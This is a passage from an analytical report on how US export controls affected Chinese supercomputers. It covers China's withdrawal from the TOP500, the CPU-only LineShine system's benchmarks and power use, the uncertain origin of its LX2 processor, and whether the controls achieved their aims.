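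The unnamed leader of China's top-100 list may be a better guide. It has 15,974,400 cores, exactly one and a half times as many as TaihuLight. A machine with the same number of chips and half as many cores again on each would have precisely that total, so this is quite possibly a smaller relative of OceanLight. Its cores average 30.5 billion operations a second on HPL:

39 million × 30.5 billion ≈ 1.19 exaflop/s

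This estimate lies between OceanLight's reported sustained and peak speeds. Larger machines are usually somewhat less efficient, which would bring the estimate closer to 1.05. However, the relationship between the two machines is a guess, and the paper's core count may be rounded.

The estimate depends heavily on the machine chosen for comparison. Frontier averages 149 billion operations a second per core, and at that rate OceanLight would reach 5.8 exaflop/s. That figure is far too high because most of Frontier's "cores" are units of graphics processors, each of which does far more work than a Sunway core.

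### Did the April 2021 listing cause the silence?

The most direct testimony about motive came in 2022 from an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the work, who said that providing data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, also attributed the reluctance to submit data partly to the risk of US sanctions. Dongarra later told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing feared tougher American action if it boasted about its machines, Asia Financial reported.

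That fear was reasonable. In 2019 BIS had singled out three organisations as leaders of China's exascale effort, so a record score could well have attracted its attention. But these accounts concern US pressure in general. The scientist mentioned the "trade frictions" of recent years, and by then BIS had listed Chinese supercomputing organisations in three rounds.

Shuguang is the clearest evidence that China began withholding its fastest machines from the TOP500 before the April 2021 listing. China withheld Shuguang before the June 2019 listings, when only the 2015 listings applied to its supercomputing centres. Withholding the machine did not protect Sugon, which BIS listed in June 2019.

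The timing is much closer for OceanLight and Tianhe-3. They ran HPL in March 2021, the listing took effect on 8 April, and the next TOP500 came out in June. The Next Platform inferred from its conversation in April that the decision to keep quiet came "early, if not in advance". It did not give the exact day of the conversation, so the decision may have come before or after 8 April. The sequence shows that the listing did not start the practice, but not whether these two machines would have appeared in the TOP500 without it.

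The Next Platform's sources also suspected a competitive motive. Frontier was due on the November 2021 list, and a Chinese machine that entered in June might have held first place for only six months. Frontier was late, but Chinese officials could not have known in the spring that it would be. Another suggestion was that China could make the ranking less valuable by staying away. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, warned in 2022 that it was unclear whether there had been any order from above.

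The new restrictions might partly explain a large drop in China's combined computing speed on the June 2021 list. China had 26 fewer systems than in November 2020, and its combined speed fell from 564.0 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2020) to 445.3. Losing 26 machines from the bottom of the list, at under 2 petaflop/s each, would explain at most 52 petaflop/s of that 119-petaflop/s drop. Some larger Chinese machines must have left as well, perhaps because their owners had retired them. The organisers said there was little "definitive proof" of why the Chinese count had fallen.

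The steepest fall in ordinary entries came two years later, and Hsiao attributes part of it to the Commerce Department adding Inspur to the Entity List in March 2023. The number of Inspur machines in the TOP500 fell from 43 in June 2023 to 11 in November 2024, while China's total fell by 71. Even if all 32 lost Inspur machines were in China, they would account for less than half of China's decline.

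The listing could only make it harder for Inspur to build replacement machines, not remove computers that were already running. Lenovo, which was not on the Entity List, had supplied both new Chinese entries in November 2022, yet the June 2023 list had no new Chinese machine from any manufacturer. A broad decision to stop submitting to the TOP500 explains this better than a shortage of parts at one company. Such a decision may still have been a reaction to US controls, including the much wider chip restrictions of October 2022.

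Ordinary submissions continued for at least a year and a half after the April 2021 listing, so the listing is a poor explanation for their end. Organisations on the Entity List could also still take part, as LineShine entered the ranking five years after BIS listed the centre that houses it.

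## Did the listing hold back the supercomputers it was aimed at?

The April 2021 listing did not stop the Shenzhen centre from building the fastest computer in the TOP500. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the ranking at No. 1 in June 2026 and stayed there in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten and no other big system from China. TOP500 credits the machine to Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co., Ltd., a name that matches one of the centre's aliases in the 2021 rule.

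However, LineShine is a poor test of that listing alone. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) dates the start of hardware development to 2023. By then the October 2022 controls were also in force, so the machine's success or failure reflects all the US measures together.

### How LineShine works

LineShine has no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in almost all the other leading machines. It runs entirely on the LX2 processor, which has 304 cores and follows Armv9, the successor to the Arm specification that Phytium licensed. Each core has a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, so the LX2 can do the arithmetic that GPUs do in other machines. The chief designer is Lu Yutong, a professor whose team developed the machine, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026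 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026).

A fast processor also needs a fast supply of data. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the processor's package. This memory delivers about 4 terabytes a second. Another 256 gigabytes of slower memory sit outside the package.

The published figures agree with one another. *CerebroSim*, a paper about a brain simulation on LineShine, gives 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) with two LX2s each, or 608 cores per node. That comes to 13,789,440 cores, exactly the number in the TOP500. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, worked out that each core does 128 double-precision operations per clock cycle. At 1.55 billion cycles a second, the theoretical peak is therefore:

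128 × 1.55 billion × 13,789,440 ≈ 2.736 exaflop/s

The HPL score is also consistent with the reported problem size and running time. Dongarra gives the size as 37,647,359 equations, and Lockwood gives the time as 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. The (2/3)n³ formula gives about 3.56 × 10²² operations, and dividing by the time gives 2.198 exaflop/s.

### More speed for more power

LineShine displaced El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Japan's Fugaku is another useful comparison, because it also has no GPUs and its builders were free to buy American chips.

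| | LineShine | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL (exaflop/s) | 2.198 | 1.809 | 0.442 |
| Theoretical peak (exaflop/s) | 2.736 | 2.821 | 0.537 |
| HPL as a share of peak | 80% | 64% | 82% |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| Gigaflop/s per watt | 52.1 | 60.9 | 14.8 |
| HPCG (petaflop/s) | 22.0 | 17.4 | 16.0 |
| HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

LineShine is 21.5 per cent faster than El Capitan on HPL (2.198/1.809) but draws 42 per cent more power (42.2/29.7). It achieves 52.1 gigaflop/s (billion operations a second) per watt, against El Capitan's 60.9, so it does about 15 per cent less work for the same electricity. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would need 36.1 megawatts to reach the same score, about 6 megawatts less than it draws.

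El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak speed, but LineShine outperforms it because it achieves a larger share of its own peak in practice. Lockwood attributes this partly to LineShine having no separate GPUs to copy data to and from.

Harold (2026), in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, concluded that China had reached first place "with scale and electricity rather than efficiency". That seems a little harsh, because LineShine does twice as much work per watt as Aurora, an American exascale machine with Intel processors and GPUs. It does nearly as much as Frontier, an American machine that entered the list four years earlier and achieves 55.0 gigaflop/s per watt. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, called LineShine's efficiency "very impressive" for a machine without GPUs.

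### What the other two benchmarks measure

HPL suits processors that are fast at arithmetic, because they can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory. A second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves a system of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. The processor fetches many numbers and does little with each, so the speed it reaches depends mainly on the memory and network, as it does when running much scientific software.

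LineShine also came first on this test, with 22.0 petaflop/s. That is 0.8 per cent of its peak, which is normal for this test, and El Capitan's share is even lower. Real programs can be just as demanding. The CerebroSim brain simulation reached 24.4 petaflop/s on 18,432 nodes, according to Dongarra, or about 1.1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical peak.

The HPCG result also counters an old criticism of Chinese supercomputers, that their builders designed them to do well on Linpack and little else. TaihuLight scored 0.371 petaflop/s on HPCG in Dongarra's comparison. LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on Linpack but 59 times as fast on HPCG.

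The third test, HPL-MxP, is more relevant to AI. It solves a dense system of equations mostly with less precise numbers, often 16 bits long, and then corrects the answer to full 64-bit accuracy. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its HPL score. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times its HPL score. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes LineShine's modest gain to a design without special hardware for low-precision arithmetic.

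Better software could not add much, because the 3.6-fold gain is already close to the limit of four. An LX2's 16-bit peak is 241.2 trillion operations a second, exactly four times its 64-bit peak. Germany's JUPITER Booster, which is less than half as fast on HPL and drew 15.8 megawatts on that test, virtually tied with LineShine on HPL-MxP.

Developers train AI models mostly with low-precision numbers, so LineShine is an expensive way to train them, but it can do so. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* reported a speed of 1.54 exaflops for AI training on 20,480 nodes.

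Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built huge AI systems, but most such companies do not compete for a place on the TOP500, so most of LineShine's rivals in AI are missing from it. Cozma gives the example of xAI's Colossus 2, which has more than 550,000 Nvidia GPUs. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies submitted their machines.

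### Who made the processor?

The LX2's designer and manufacturer have not been publicly identified. Dongarra, who visited China and wrote the most detailed technical account of LineShine, notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated".

Many articles name Huawei. Much of this goes back to Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, who called the chip "Huawei's LX2" in the spring of 2026. Later coverage often cited Jon Peddie's firm, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. Some circumstantial evidence does point to Huawei:

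- The first construction phase linked 100 servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, according to PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors*.
- LineShine's software includes Huawei's mathematics library and its Hyper MPI, which passes messages between nodes. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a physics paper, lists Hyper MPI and the BiSheng compiler for its runs on the machine.

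Huawei is a reasonable guess on this evidence, but a customer can run Huawei's software on an Arm chip that another company designed.

The factory that made the LX2 is harder to identify. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* suggests that the Chinese foundry SMIC made it on a 7-nanometre-class process, because TSMC is off limits. But nobody has documented the chip, and that inference is weak. TrendForce (2025) relayed a teardown in which another recent Chinese server chip, Huawei's Kunpeng 930, reportedly contained computing parts made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. This is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese-designed chip was made in a Chinese factory, though it is not evidence about the LX2 itself. Lockwood also thinks foreign factories may have handled some of the manufacturing or assembly.

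Little is known about the memory either. Lockwood infers from the faster memory's capacity and speed that it is HBM2e, an older standard. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT may have begun shipping HBM2e in 2025, which would fit with LineShine coming online at the end of that year. Cozma thinks the faster memory is probably not conventional HBM and may be a Chinese development. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper based on tests with a pilot system, calls it only "on-package memory". Lockwood could not tell from the slower memory's measured speed whether its chips were Chinese or foreign.

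These gaps matter because "domestic" can mean several things. The Global Times article *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) presents LineShine as fully domestically developed. TechSpot points out that its instruction set is British. Much of its software is open source, and Lockwood notes that some of it grew out of work the US government paid for.

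Footnote 4 covers the Shenzhen centre as well as Phytium, so a foundry using American equipment would have needed a licence to make the LX2 for the centre. LineShine may therefore show either that China can do without American technology or that someone supplied that technology despite the rules, and the benchmark results would be the same in both cases.

On 16 November 2026, the day the new TOP500 came out, BIS issued a rule tightening requirements for foundries and for companies that package and test chips, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The article describes the rule's effect on AI chipmakers and does not connect it with LineShine.

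### Did the controls work?

Lockwood makes a strong case that the ban was "ineffective in stopping China from achieving world-leading computational capability". He wrote that no other country, not even the United States, could build such a machine from a mostly domestic supply chain. At the June conference in Hamburg, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese machines in the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood read LineShine's entry as a message that being on the Entity List no longer mattered.

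Goodrich told Reuters that China wanted the world to think export controls were useless and was "hoping we ignore the details". The main one is that LineShine has no advanced AI chips, which Reuters considered a likely result of US controls on the tools for making them. Harold similarly concluded that China had built a supercomputer despite the controls, but that they had so far kept it from building an AI supercomputer.

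This is a better defence of the October 2022 controls than of the 2021 listing. In 2021 the Commerce Department was worried about weapons research, much of which is simulation of the kind LineShine does well. LineShine's first place in 64-bit arithmetic is close to what the department wanted to prevent.

Harold's conclusion about AI is also too strong. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes AI training on LineShine and on a second Chinese exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-type accelerators each, about 45,000 in all. China therefore had at least one other way to build an exascale machine, so LineShine's lack of GPUs may have been partly a choice. Fugaku's designers also chose not to use GPUs, although no US ban applied to them.

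The controls may have made LineShine more expensive, even if they did not stop it. The added expense would include the 6-megawatt penalty and the work of designing a processor and a network that the centre might otherwise have bought. Lockwood doubts that the LX2 will appear in any other system, because some of its features are so specialised. If so, the cost of the design cannot be spread over other machines. It is harder to show that the controls caused a long delay. The builders went from the start of hardware development to a working machine in about three years, and two other Chinese machines had reportedly passed one exaflop/s in 2021.

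Lockwood also says the blacklisting forced China to develop its own supercomputing supply chain. It probably added to the pressure, since a centre that cannot buy American chips has a strong reason to buy Chinese ones. But TaihuLight was already running on Chinese processors in 2016, so the 2021 listing can at most have strengthened an effort that was well under way.

BIS gave footnote 4 the more modest aim of limiting the US contribution. A government willing to spend enough can build a supercomputer without American parts, and a trade rule can only force it to do so. By that standard, the controls succeeded if LineShine contains no restricted US technology and no foundry used American equipment to make its chips, but nobody outside the project can check this.

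It is unclear whether LineShine was a state project. Dongarra's hosts in China told him that the builders had used no government funding and so felt free to submit results to the TOP500, according to a New York Times report that Lockwood quotes. Lockwood heard that the builders still had to fight officials for permission. He noted that nobody at the conference said who had paid, and the Shenzhen city government owns the centre. Addison Snell, chief executive of the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by the decision to submit the machine and seek recognition, but not by its speed.

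### What would have happened without the listing?

Without the April 2021 listing, but with other US export controls in place, LineShine would have faced almost the same obstacles. Dongarra puts its peak at 30.87 petaflop/s per cabinet, so four of its 90 or so cabinets would exceed the 100-petaflop/s threshold in the October 2022 rule. Its builders would therefore have needed a licence for American parts even if BIS had never listed the Shenzhen centre.

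That leaves the eighteen months from April 2021 to October 2022. If the Shenzhen centre had not been listed, it could have bought or stockpiled many American goods without a licence during that time. Showing that the listing held the centre back would require evidence that it planned a machine in those months and then dropped or redesigned it.

China's best reported HPL speed rose at least 11-fold in the five years between TaihuLight and the exascale machines of March 2021, but LineShine, another five years later, is only about twice as fast as those machines. Something other than export controls must explain much of this slowdown, because progress slowed in the United States too. El Capitan's builders could buy any American chip they liked, yet it is only 1.3 times as fast as Frontier, which joined the TOP500 in 2022. China may also have faster machines that it has not submitted.

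### Can a benchmark show military use?

A TOP500 score measures how fast a computer solves equations, so it cannot confirm or refute the Commerce Department's claim of military use. El Capitan, which the US government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons, ran the same test.

LineShine's published uses are civilian. Dongarra lists climate forecasts, earthquake simulation and a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds that took 22.6 hours. Scientists used the machine for 14 Gordon Bell prize submissions. Lu said it was open to international collaboration, and Lockwood met a non-Chinese researcher who was already using it.

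But some of this research could also help weapons designers. One project simulates turbulence close to a surface, and another uses about 10 billion grid cells to simulate airflow around a whole aircraft. Engineers need the same kind of calculation for both airliners and missiles. These projects show what LineShine can do, but they are not evidence that the military uses it. LineShine is open to foreign scientists, though that does not rule out other users.

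A weapons laboratory does not need the world's fastest computer. The military aerodynamics centre in the Washington Post's investigation used a Phytium machine far slower than LineShine. If the listing denied such a laboratory a modest upgrade, it may have achieved part of its purpose without affecting the TOP500 ranking.
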